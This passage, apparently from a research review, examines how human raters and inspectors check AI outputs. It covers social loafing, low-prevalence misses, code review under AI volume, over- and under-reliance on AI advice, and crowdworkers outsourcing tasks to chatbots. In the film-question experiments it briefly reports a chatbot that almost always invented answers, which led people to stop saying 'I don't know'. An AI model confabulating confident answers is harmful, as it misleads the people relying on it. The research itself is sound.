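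For an employer, the right remedy depends on the explanation. Breaks and variety should help a bored rater, while a rater who correctly expects few faults needs a reason to expect more. Urging raters to try harder may do little in either case. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* suggests that rarity may account for about half of missed cancers and that people have little voluntary control over the effect. This complicates the economic models, in which workers choose their effort. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. These bursts raise the fault rate much as sentinel items do.

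### The robot that missed five defects

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people inspect less carefully after a robot has done the same inspection. They were looking for social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. Earlier research had found more loafing when a partner performs well, when contributions overlap and when nobody can tell who did what.

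The analysis covered 42 students, who each inspected 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. The images came in four blocks of 80, with 24 defects per block. Every image was blurred except for a small square that followed the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of each board a student uncovered and for how long.

About half of the students worked alone. The others believed they were double-checking an industrial robot arm, which they had watched moving a camera over some boards. In fact, the robot inspected nothing, and the researchers had scripted its red marks. The marks were perfect for the first three blocks but omitted five defects in the fourth, so they covered 94.8% of the defects overall.

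Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while students working after the robot found 3.3. Yet the two groups uncovered similar areas, roughly 90% of each board, and spent similar amounts of time. Both groups said afterwards that they had tried hard and felt responsible for the result.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot were "looking but not seeing", still moving the mouse but thinking less about what it revealed. In an earlier study of automated assistance, people uncovered information that would have exposed an error but missed the error, and afterwards had no idea what the information had been.

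The result is tentative. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers predicted the direction in advance, but the groups were small. The formal comparisons of area and time also leave out the fourth block, the only one in which the robot missed anything, though search times stayed similar in that block too.

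The gap could also come from the low-prevalence effect or reasonable trust in the robot rather than social loafing, because the two groups had seen different numbers of unmarked defects. By the start of the fourth block, students working alone had encountered 72, while those with the robot had encountered none. A comparison with unmarked boards on which defects were equally rare would help separate these explanations.

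Whatever the cause, the experiment is a reason to be cautious about inferring effort from time logs. A rating company might record how long each item stays open, how far the rater scrolls and where the mouse goes. The students' logs were at least as detailed, but nothing in them indicated that one group would miss more than twice as many of the five defects (1.7 against 0.8). The researchers could detect the difference only because they already knew about the defects.

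Both groups sped up from about 19 seconds per image to 11. For students working alone, most of the extra speed probably came from practice, because they found about 80% of defects across the whole experiment and 85% of the last five. An employer who looked only at time might have mistaken it for disengagement.

### Checking after another person

Many workplaces have a second person check the first person's work. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two experiments on this practice. Participants searched simulated mammograms for the letter E, which appeared in only a tenth of the 320 images. The frame around the images changed colour when participants took too long.

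In the first experiment, second inspectors did not see what the first had marked. The 60 participants showed no sign of loafing in area searched, time spent or targets found, whether they worked alone, first or second. One person alone found 40% of the targets, while two people's combined results covered 71%.

In the second experiment, with 57 participants, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek scripted these marks to be perfect for three blocks and absent from the fourth, which left nine targets for the second inspector to find.

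| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Area inspected | 89% | 91% | 87% |
| Targets found in the last block, out of 9 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| False alarms in the whole experiment | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

Second inspectors spent significantly less time than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone, and the differences in targets found could easily be due to chance. So the experiment did not confirm the loafing Cymek had predicted, but it can't rule out a moderate amount, because groups of about 20 can reliably reveal only large differences. The clearest result is that second inspectors raised fewer false alarms than either other group, which resembles the stricter criterion of signal detection theory. First inspectors may have worked harder because somebody would see their marks, although that difference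 narrowly missed significance.

Earlier experiments that Cymek reviews found stronger effects. Cymek and Manzey (2022) gave people a quality-control task in a simulated chemical plant, along with two other tasks. Those who saw a reliable first inspector's ratings checked much less, while the others kept checking. The extra workload may explain the difference from the mammogram task. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people caught fewer of a machine's errors when they had other tasks to do. A rater with nothing else to do might therefore be less prone to complacency than one who is also writing justifications and keeping track of a quota.

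The partner's quality also matters. In a document-checking experiment by Conte and Jacobs (1997), second readers spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. Bertović (2016) told some second inspectors of copper components that their partner was highly experienced, but the partner found only 66% of the flaws. These inspectors did no worse than others who had heard nothing about their partner's experience, apparently because seeing the partner's mistakes outweighed the reputation. Cymek also cites two studies in which people tried harder to make up for a weak partner, an effect called social compensation.

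By analogy, raters may work harder on a visibly poor model than on a good one, and a few obvious mistakes might keep them alert. The experiments also support hiding any earlier verdict, human or AI, from a second rater, at least when the raters are busy. The mammogram pairs did well because they often missed different targets, so a second opinion adds less if the same confident tone misleads both raters.

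### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Laboratory sessions last an hour or two, and participants know that someone is studying them. In code review, researchers can observe people for longer as they check AI outputs as part of their job. Developers submit changes as pull requests, and colleagues traditionally read the changes before they are added to the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

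The total volume of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. A typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

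This pattern suggests disengagement, although a silent approval can also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong. The company also caused much of the change by sending more work to AI reviewers and eventually letting some code changes through automatically. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to approval and merging. Overload therefore explains the pattern better than blind trust in AI code.

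Other studies of code review have mixed results. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub received no review and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, in open-source AI projects, the human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code. These findings are compatible if humans review a smaller share of AI-written changes but give more attention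 to the ones they review.

Despite the thinner review at He and colleagues' company, engineers did not later revert, or undo, a larger share of changes. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because reverts should have jumped if reviewers had begun approving code that immediately broke the product. Authors also didn't make an unusual number of bug fixes in the week or two after their AI-written changes.

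But a revert requires somebody to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. The revert rate therefore leaves out dormant security holes, faults that engineers fix in later work, and code that functions but is hard to maintain. Even at a steady revert rate, twice as many changes means twice as many reverts, although at this company reverts grew more slowly than output.

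A steady revert rate also can't show whether the human reviewers were still catching mistakes. The AI may have written better code, or the automated reviewers may have caught what people missed. If so, reading less was a reasonable use of the reviewers' time, as it is for Qi and Wang's well-informed worker. Preference labels lack even this imperfect check, because nothing visibly breaks when a rater picks the wrong answer.

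### From circuit boards to long answers

A rater reading two long answers has some advantages over Mackworth's participants, who had to notice skips of a pointer that were gone in a second. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that screening images, unlike those skips, stay in view until the reader moves on. Text does too, so a rater can reread a suspicious sentence, or take a break if the quota allows. The low-prevalence effect and complacency therefore seem more relevant to rating than the vigilance decrement.

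A rater who compares two answers can't simply approve both, but could still change what they look for if mistakes are rare. After finding no factual mistake in 200 comparisons, the rater may stop checking facts and choose on style, while spending as long on each comparison as before.

The larger difference is in competence. The circuit-board students had a picture of a sound board and examples of all three defects beside them, and they took a test beforehand to confirm that they could identify each type. When they missed a crack, they had probably not looked at it attentively, and a second look might have been enough to find it. A rater with no medical training could give answer A's claim about warfarin complete attention and still see nothing wrong with it.

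## Experiments on people given AI advice

Trying harder may not help someone judge a stranger's maths ability from a résumé or recall the colour of a cartoon turtle, so an AI's answer is very tempting. Four sets of experiments measured what people do with such answers. In all of them, people received AI advice before giving their own answer, so the results apply most directly to assisted rating and less to unaided comparisons.

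### Recruiters with a better or worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether a more accurate AI makes professionals less careful. The 181 recruiters in the experiment earned their usual hourly rates, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua had built the applications from the records of people who took an international test of adult skills, so the right answers were known.

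Some recruiters worked without AI. The others saw recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time, and their instructions stated its accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each decision. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, which had no feedback, and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures below are the average for recruiters without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimate of each AI's effect.

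| AI accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Correct decisions | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that the better AI led recruiters to "fall asleep at the wheel", but the experiment is better evidence that people work harder alongside an AI they know to be fallible than that they slack off alongside a good one. Recruiters with the better AI spent almost 40% less time on each application than those with the weaker, 75% AI. But they spent only 1.4 seconds less than recruiters with no AI, a difference that could easily be chance, and opened about as many parts of each application. Recruiters with the weaker AI took ten seconds longer. Cymek's review of inspection experiments describes a similar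 effect, in which people try harder to make up for a weak partner.

The difference in accuracy, 75.4% versus 74.4%, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI scored about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point measure that also accounts for their confidence, but that difference is on the edge of statistical significance.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, raises a more basic objection. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85%-accurate AI would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%. On this view, the recruiters relied on the AI too little, and the simplest way to improve the decisions would be to remove the recruiters. The figures for agreement and accuracy support Collins. They imply that recruiters overruled this AI on about 26 of every 100 applications, and that about 18 of those 26 decisions were mistakes.

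The agreement figures overstate how much recruiters deferred to the AI. Recruiters who ignored the near-perfect AI would still have agreed with it about 72% of the time, because they would have been right that often on their own. They actually agreed with it 85% of the time, although the instructions described it as correct in more than 99% of cases. Recruiters agreed with the 75%-accurate AI less often than the roughly 61% expected if they had ignored it (assuming their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's). Some may have deliberately contradicted it.

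Collins also notes that the descriptions of the AIs differed in tone, not just in numbers. The 85% AI had been "performing very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the 75% AI had been "performing well" and made "some mistakes". It is unclear which difference recruiters reacted to. Collins suspects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in time.

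### Following wrong answers

Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew how often their AI made mistakes, but people who consult a chatbot usually don't. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) secretly varied an AI's accuracy in three experiments with 1,372 people. The participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

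Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation either way.

The first experiment involved 359 people in a laboratory, about a third of whom had no chatbot. Those who had one opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80%. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Including puzzles on which they didn't open it, people with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong.

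The 80% figure can overstate the effect of wrong advice. People without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by choosing the same tempting answer, so many who "followed" the wrong advice would have made the mistake anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% better measures the harm. If it came entirely from puzzles on which people opened the chat, wrong advice led to about 27 fewer correct answers per 100 consultations, which is a lot for puzzles that can be solved with a minute of arithmetic. However, the chatbot was right about half the time, and people with access to it scored about 51% overall, slightly better than people without it.

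Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people delegate some of the work but keep thinking about the result. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer submitted it in 73% of cases, which Shaw and Nave classify as surrender. People rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle in another 20% of cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7%.

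This classification depends on what people answered, not on how hard they thought. It counts people as having surrendered if they copied the wrong answer without reading it, which shows a lack of effort, but also if they studied the explanation and found it convincing, which shows a lack of competence. Lack of effort probably explains much of the result, because the puzzles are easy to check, but the experiments don't measure how much.

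The experiments also do not show why people find the advice so attractive. In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw points to the AI's confident manner, its few signs of doubt and its apparent expertise in every subject. This is plausible, but the experiments did not vary the chatbot's manner. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that they also did not test whether human-like features cause people to surrender.

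The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. This made people less accurate, but no more likely to follow wrong advice once they had asked for it (72%, compared with 75% without a limit). However, about two thirds of the people who rejected wrong advice under time pressure still failed to solve the puzzle, compared with about a quarter across all three experiments. This was partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. A rater with a tight quota might similarly suspect an error without having time to identify it.

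### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A rater who can't judge an item may help the employer by declining to. Shaw and Nave did not measure whether people declined to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro measured this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They could always leave an answer blank or write that they didn't know.

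The researchers chose these questions so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Online text seldom mentions such details, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always invented an answer. From the second experiment onwards, participants saw wrong answers that the researchers had saved. In the last three experiments, the researchers also offered some participants money for accuracy. The table shows the share of questions that people declined to answer.

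| Experiment | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid for accuracy | AI, paid for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: saved answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: also asked for confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminders about payment | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Abstention almost disappeared whenever advice was available. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 among unpaid participants and from 38 to 74 among paid ones. Yet across the unpaid groups in the last three experiments, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. The advice therefore led people to make mistakes on questions they would have answered correctly by themselves, as well as on questions they would have left blank.

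Participants may have been delegating sensibly, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they can't have been, because the advice was wrong. The errors are clear in hindsight, but participants did not know how the researchers had chosen the questions. Many had probably found chatbots fairly reliable on films, and the stronger models the researchers tried were often right on all but the hardest question. Someone who thinks an answer is probably correct has a good reason to stop saying "I don't know". The more worrying finding is that so few people wondered whether a chatbot would know the colour of a team's uniform.

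Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether abstention falls as far when the AI is usually right. If people stop abstaining because they expect the advice to be right, abstention should fall at least as far.

### What bonuses and feedback change

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, about half of the 450 participants were offered 20 cents for each correct answer and a chance to win $20, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than just more suspicious of it.

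Wrong advice still had a large effect on people who received bonuses and feedback. They solved 64% of the puzzles when no chatbot was available, but only 46% when the chatbot was wrong. Because the same people received both, the experiment can't separate the effect of the bonuses from that of the feedback. Feedback may have mattered a great deal, since people who get it quickly learn that the chatbot is often wrong, but raters rarely get similar feedback.

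In the film experiments, paid participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining. Under this rule, people should answer only if they think they are more likely to be right than wrong. Payment made people ask for advice less often. In experiment 3, for example, paid participants requested it on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and answered 16% correctly rather than 11%. But they abstained on only 8% of the questions, so they got about three quarters wrong and lost an average of 6 cents per question, compared with about half a cent for paid participants without AI.

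Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of payment on abstention, but it did not do so reliably. Payment raised the abstention rate by a few percentage points or not at all, with or without AI advice, while AI advice lowered it by much more.

Bonuses and feedback may have helped more with the puzzles because participants could solve them with effort, but could not work out the colour of a turtle by reasoning. This fits the earlier distinction between effort and competence, although the bonus amounts and the feedback also differed. Participants in the film experiments could have looked up the answers, but the researchers did not record whether they did.

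### Trusting the AI too little

People sometimes overrule AI advice rather than simply deferring to it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters overruled the 85%-accurate AI about a quarter of the time. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), fact-checkers recruited online also overruled their AI, even when its confidence was fairly high. In the study's first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct judgment plus a chance to win $20, and saw the right answer after each statement.

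Participants saw each statement alongside an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers had adjusted GPT-4o's estimates so that, for example, about 80% of the statements marked 80% were true. They explained this and checked that participants understood it.

People worked less when the AI's estimate was more certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it gave a 50% chance of being true. Yet they also gave the AI's estimates too little weight. Whenever the AI put the probability below 33% or above 69%, people were less accurate than they would have been if they had followed it. When the AI's estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, whereas following it would have been no better than flipping a coin. These gains and losses almost cancelled out, so people were right on 73.5% of the statements, compared with 73.3%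 for the AI alone.

This means a person can check less and still defer too little to the AI. Someone might glance at a statement, feel sure it is false, skip the search and overrule an AI that was right.

In a second stage with new participants, Agarwal and colleagues compared showing the AI's estimates with hiding them. Showing them reduced the average time per statement from about 48 seconds to 45 but raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, so the benefit of the information outweighed the loss of effort. Accuracy was higher still, at 74.9%, when the AI decided the cases where its predictions were highly confident and people decided only the uncertain ones. This is close to the remedy that Collins proposes for the recruiters, except that it keeps people involved in the cases where they are useful.

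The main reason people underused the AI seems to be overconfidence in their own judgment. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that people called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to give the AI proper weight would add only 0.1. These estimates depend on assumptions about how people combine information, and the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance. An earlier study found a different pattern in radiologists, who judged their own abilities fairly well but distrusted the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals and amateurs may differ in this way.

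A better AI would not necessarily solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol with web access judges 86.4% of a sample of the statements correctly. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that people given its estimates would judge only 83.0% correctly if they responded to them as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. They would still do better than the AI on some uncertain cases, but would lose more accuracy by overruling it on the rest.

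In Shaw and Nave's study, people followed 80% of the chatbot's wrong answers, but only on the puzzles where they chose to ask it. On nearly half of the puzzles they didn't ask, and so gave it no weight. The chatbot also gave reasons for its answers, whereas the fact-checkers saw only a probability, with no argument to persuade them. They could search for evidence and saw how often the AI was right. Any of these differences might explain why the fact-checkers relied on AI less.

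### Who is most prone

Trust in AI is the most consistent predictor of following wrong advice. Shaw and Nave used their combined data to compare people who submitted the chatbot's wrong answer with people who rejected it and solved the puzzle. People who scored one standard deviation higher on trust had more than four times the odds of submitting the wrong answer. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had odds about 63% lower, and those who scored that much higher on enjoyment of effortful thinking had about half the odds. The last two traits are less dependable predictors because neither predicted whether people followed the chatbot's advice in the second experiment.

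Intelligence could protect people by making checking easier or by making an error more obvious once they check, and the results can't distinguish between the two. High trust is also ambiguous, since it may come from laziness or from reasonable experience with chatbots that are usually right.

People with more professional experience seem to rely less on AI advice. Among Dell'Acqua's recruiters, the near-perfect AI improved accuracy by 17 percentage points for the less experienced but only 11 for the more experienced. With the 75%-accurate AI, the more experienced recruiters gained 3 points and the less experienced gained almost nothing. The groups were small, so some of this may be chance. If expert raters behave similarly, they will catch more of a weak model's mistakes than novices do, but will also reject more of a strong model's correct answers.

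### When the AI output is the thing being judged

Raters may read more critically than the people in these experiments, who only wanted an answer, because a rater's job is to look for mistakes. But raters can't choose to work without the AI, as people did on nearly half of the puzzles. The closest parallel is the film experiment in which advice appeared automatically, where abstention fell as much as it did when people had to ask for advice.

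Raters who compare two answers may be less affected. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a single, decisive answer removes the conflicting evidence that an ordinary web search might turn up. When two answers contradict each other, as A and B do about warfarin, the rater sees conflicting evidence again. More people would then probably admit that they don't know, if the interface lets them. If both answers contain the same mistake, the rater sees no conflict that could warn them of it.

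Fact-checking with an AI's estimate is the closest of these tasks to assisted rating, because people judge someone else's statement after seeing the AI's assessment of it. It resembles the task that Jain and colleagues gave to raters at Google DeepMind. Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that such raters will approve some wrong outputs because the AI's support led them to check less, and reject some correct ones because they overrate their own knowledge. However, the statements were short, and people could often look them up. A long medical answer is harder to check and gives a rater more reasons to believe it.

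Collins's remedy of removing the person works less well for rating than for advice. Removing a rater who approves everything would save the employer money on labels, but the employer would still not know which outputs were wrong.

Asking raters how confident they are would help somewhat. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, each ten-point rise in confidence was associated with 22% higher odds of being right. But people were about as confident on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong as on those where it was right, so an employer who kept only the labels marked "much better" would probably keep many of the mistakes that came from trusting the model.

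## Studies of paid online annotators

Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, often earn as much for a careless answer as for a careful one. Researchers have long used them to study why people do paid work carelessly. Few of these studies involved AI outputs, but one large experiment had crowdworkers approve or reject an AI's figures, which is very close to what some raters do. Since then, crowdworkers have also been able to save effort by having a chatbot do the task.

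### Settling for an acceptable answer

In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the term "satisficing" to survey answers, borrowing it from the economist Herbert Simon. It means giving an acceptable answer instead of the best one. A careful respondent works out what a question means, searches memory for relevant facts, combines them into a judgment and matches the judgment to one of the options. Someone who satisfices mildly rushes through all of these steps and often takes the first option that seems reasonable. Someone who satisfices strongly skips the searching and combining, and looks for an answer that will seem acceptable. They may agree with whatever the question asserts, give everything the same score or pick at random. Krosnick also counted "don't know" as a possible shortcut, much like quickly skipping a question on an educational test.

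People satisfice more, in Krosnick's account, when a task is difficult and when they have little ability or motivation. He suggested a rough formula:

tendency to satisfice = difficulty / (ability × motivation)

Nobody can measure difficulty, ability and motivation in common units, but their effects multiply in the formula. If difficulty doubles while ability and motivation both halve, the ratio rises eightfold.

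An item beyond a rater's competence can worsen all three causes. A long answer about warfarin doses is difficult to follow, and a rater without medical training has little ability to judge it. The rater also has less motivation to check it, as in the economic models, because checking seldom shows whether the answer is right. Bonuses and encouragement can improve motivation, but not the other two causes.

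### Pay, bonuses and a sense of purpose

Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers either nothing extra or 1, 5 or 10 cents for each set of traffic-camera images they put in chronological order. Better-paid workers completed more sets but did not sort them more accurately. They also thought the work was worth more, so they may have felt no better rewarded than lower-paid workers. The method of payment mattered more than the amount. In a second experiment, which used word puzzles, paying for each completed puzzle produced better work for less money than paying for each word found.

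A sense of purpose had a similar effect to higher pay. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013), Chandler and Kapelner hired about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers to label cells in medical images. Workers told that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers were more likely to take part and labelled more images than workers told nothing about the purpose, but their labels were not significantly better. A third group, told that the researchers would throw the labels away, labelled as many images as the uninformed group but less accurately. Raters often know little about what happens to their labels, and those who suspect that nobody uses them may behave like this third group.

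Bonuses for good work have produced conflicting results. Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that bonuses improved proofreading if they were large enough for workers to notice. The exact score needed to earn a bonus mattered much less. Bonuses made no difference on some other tasks. They concluded that a bonus helps only if a task is "effort-responsive", meaning that people can do it better by trying harder. Proofreading is effort-responsive because a second reading usually turns up more typing errors. Rereading a warfarin dose may not help a layperson judge whether it is correct.

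Mechanical Turk workers showed signs of treating ordinary pay as partly conditional on quality, because clients could reject bad work. A bonus adds less when workers already fear rejection. Experiments on bonuses can therefore reach different results without contradicting one another, because they differ in the task, the size of the bonus and how hard workers were already trying.

### Checking an AI's emissions figures

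Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested several of these ideas on people who checked AI outputs. They recruited 2,784 participants through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for one year and category of emissions, presented as "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that a language model had made on such tables.

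The experiment varied three things independently, which gave eight groups:

- Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to type in the right one.
- The AI's first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

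Beck and colleagues scored only the last seven tables, which contained four wrong figures and three correct ones for everybody.

People who had to type in a correction when they rejected a figure rejected fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong ones, as satisficing would predict, since approval took only a click. Survey respondents behave similarly once they learn that a particular answer leads to follow-up questions. However, the people who had to type corrections also rejected fewer correct figures, and they were right slightly more often overall (68% against 66%). The difference in accuracy disappeared when the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and time spent.

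The extra work therefore changed which mistakes people made more than how many, as a stricter criterion does in signal detection theory. Some people probably avoided typing by approving figures they doubted. Others may have looked for a replacement, failed to find one and realised that the AI was right. An employer who wants to know where a model fails would still be worse off, because fewer failures get reported. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and a second group correct those the first rejects.

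The bonus had no consistent effect. An average participant could expect to gain only 7.5 pence from it, or about 4% of the basic pay. Beck and colleagues also suspect that participants were already doing their best. Some sent messages about how motivated they were, and many spent longer on each table than the researchers had expected.

The kinds of mistakes people made support the view that effort was not the main limit:

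| The AI's figure | Participants who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Contained a wrong digit or was invented | 82% |
| Came from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Broke the rules for what counts as a valid figure | 31% |
| Was correct, but looked wrong without specialist knowledge | 21% |

Participants could catch the first two kinds of error by comparing numbers. The third required them to understand the rules, which were at the bottom of every screen, and the last involved two ways of accounting for purchased electricity. Participants did worse than chance on both of these, so they were not simply guessing. They spent an average of 55 seconds on a table whether they judged it correctly or not, but slower participants were somewhat more accurate once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

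Errors in the AI's first three figures did not change how people judged the rest. This contrasts with the inspection experiments in which a partner's visible mistakes kept people alert. Three tables may be too few to change anyone's mind, and participants who did not notice the early errors could not react to them.

Attitudes to AI predicted accuracy better than demographic characteristics did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical respondents rejected more of both the wrong and the correct figures, and were more accurate overall. This is a correlation, and the design favoured sceptics because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. If only one figure in a hundred had been wrong, most of their rejections would have been false alarms. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like those who viewed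 AI favourably, which suggests that employers who hire crowdworkers without asking about their attitudes to AI may get few sceptics.

Ten tables are also too few to reveal much fatigue or boredom. Because everybody saw an AI suggestion, the experiment can't show whether people would have done better without one. Beck and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which working with AI improved people's immediate performance but left them less motivated and more bored when they returned to working alone. A rater who alternates between assisted and unassisted items might have the same problem.

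### Having an AI do the task

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, produced an early and much-cited estimate of how many crowdworkers outsource their tasks to chatbots. In June 2023 they paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarise abstracts of medical papers, and collected 46 summaries from 44 people. They trained a classifier to distinguish ChatGPT's summaries from ones that people had written before chatbots were common. It classified between 33% and 46% of the new summaries as AI-generated, depending on the confidence threshold. With so few summaries, the true share could have been as low as 20% or as high as 61%.

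The researchers checked the classifier against a record of what workers typed and pasted. Workers had typed five of the 46 summaries by hand, and the classifier judged all five to be human. The other 41 involved some pasting, but many workers had reused sentences from the abstract, so pasting alone did not prove AI use. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original, the stricter version of the classifier attributed ten to AI.

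A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025), gave the same kind of task to 161 people on Prolific a few weeks later and reached a similar estimate of AI use. It then tried to discourage AI use among another 720 people. Asking them directly not to use AI and showing them the abstract as an image, which they couldn't copy, reduced estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Of 31 people whose behaviour strongly suggested AI use, 11 admitted to it.

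Later studies rely more on keystroke logs, in which a small program on the survey page records each key press, copy and paste. Typing a 60-word answer takes several hundred key presses, so if the log contains only a dozen, the text came from somewhere else. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* flagged people who pressed too few keys for the length of their answer or who pasted text, then compared each flagged answer with the recorded keystrokes by hand. This can establish that somebody did not type an answer, but not whether it came from a chatbot, another person or their own notes.

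Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, used a stricter rule for pasting because 31% of their participants copied or pasted something at least once. They suspected AI use by anyone who either copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or pasted something for every open-ended question. They also included anyone who admitted to using AI. One participant pasted "Ask ChatGPT", a button label from the chatbot's page, and deleted it before submitting the answer.

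*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference a stricter rule makes. In a pilot on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question, a figure best read as an upper limit on AI use there. In the main study, the researchers blocked pasting and added tests for bots, and only 4.7% tried to copy or paste. A few participants who passed every test still submitted identical nonsense.

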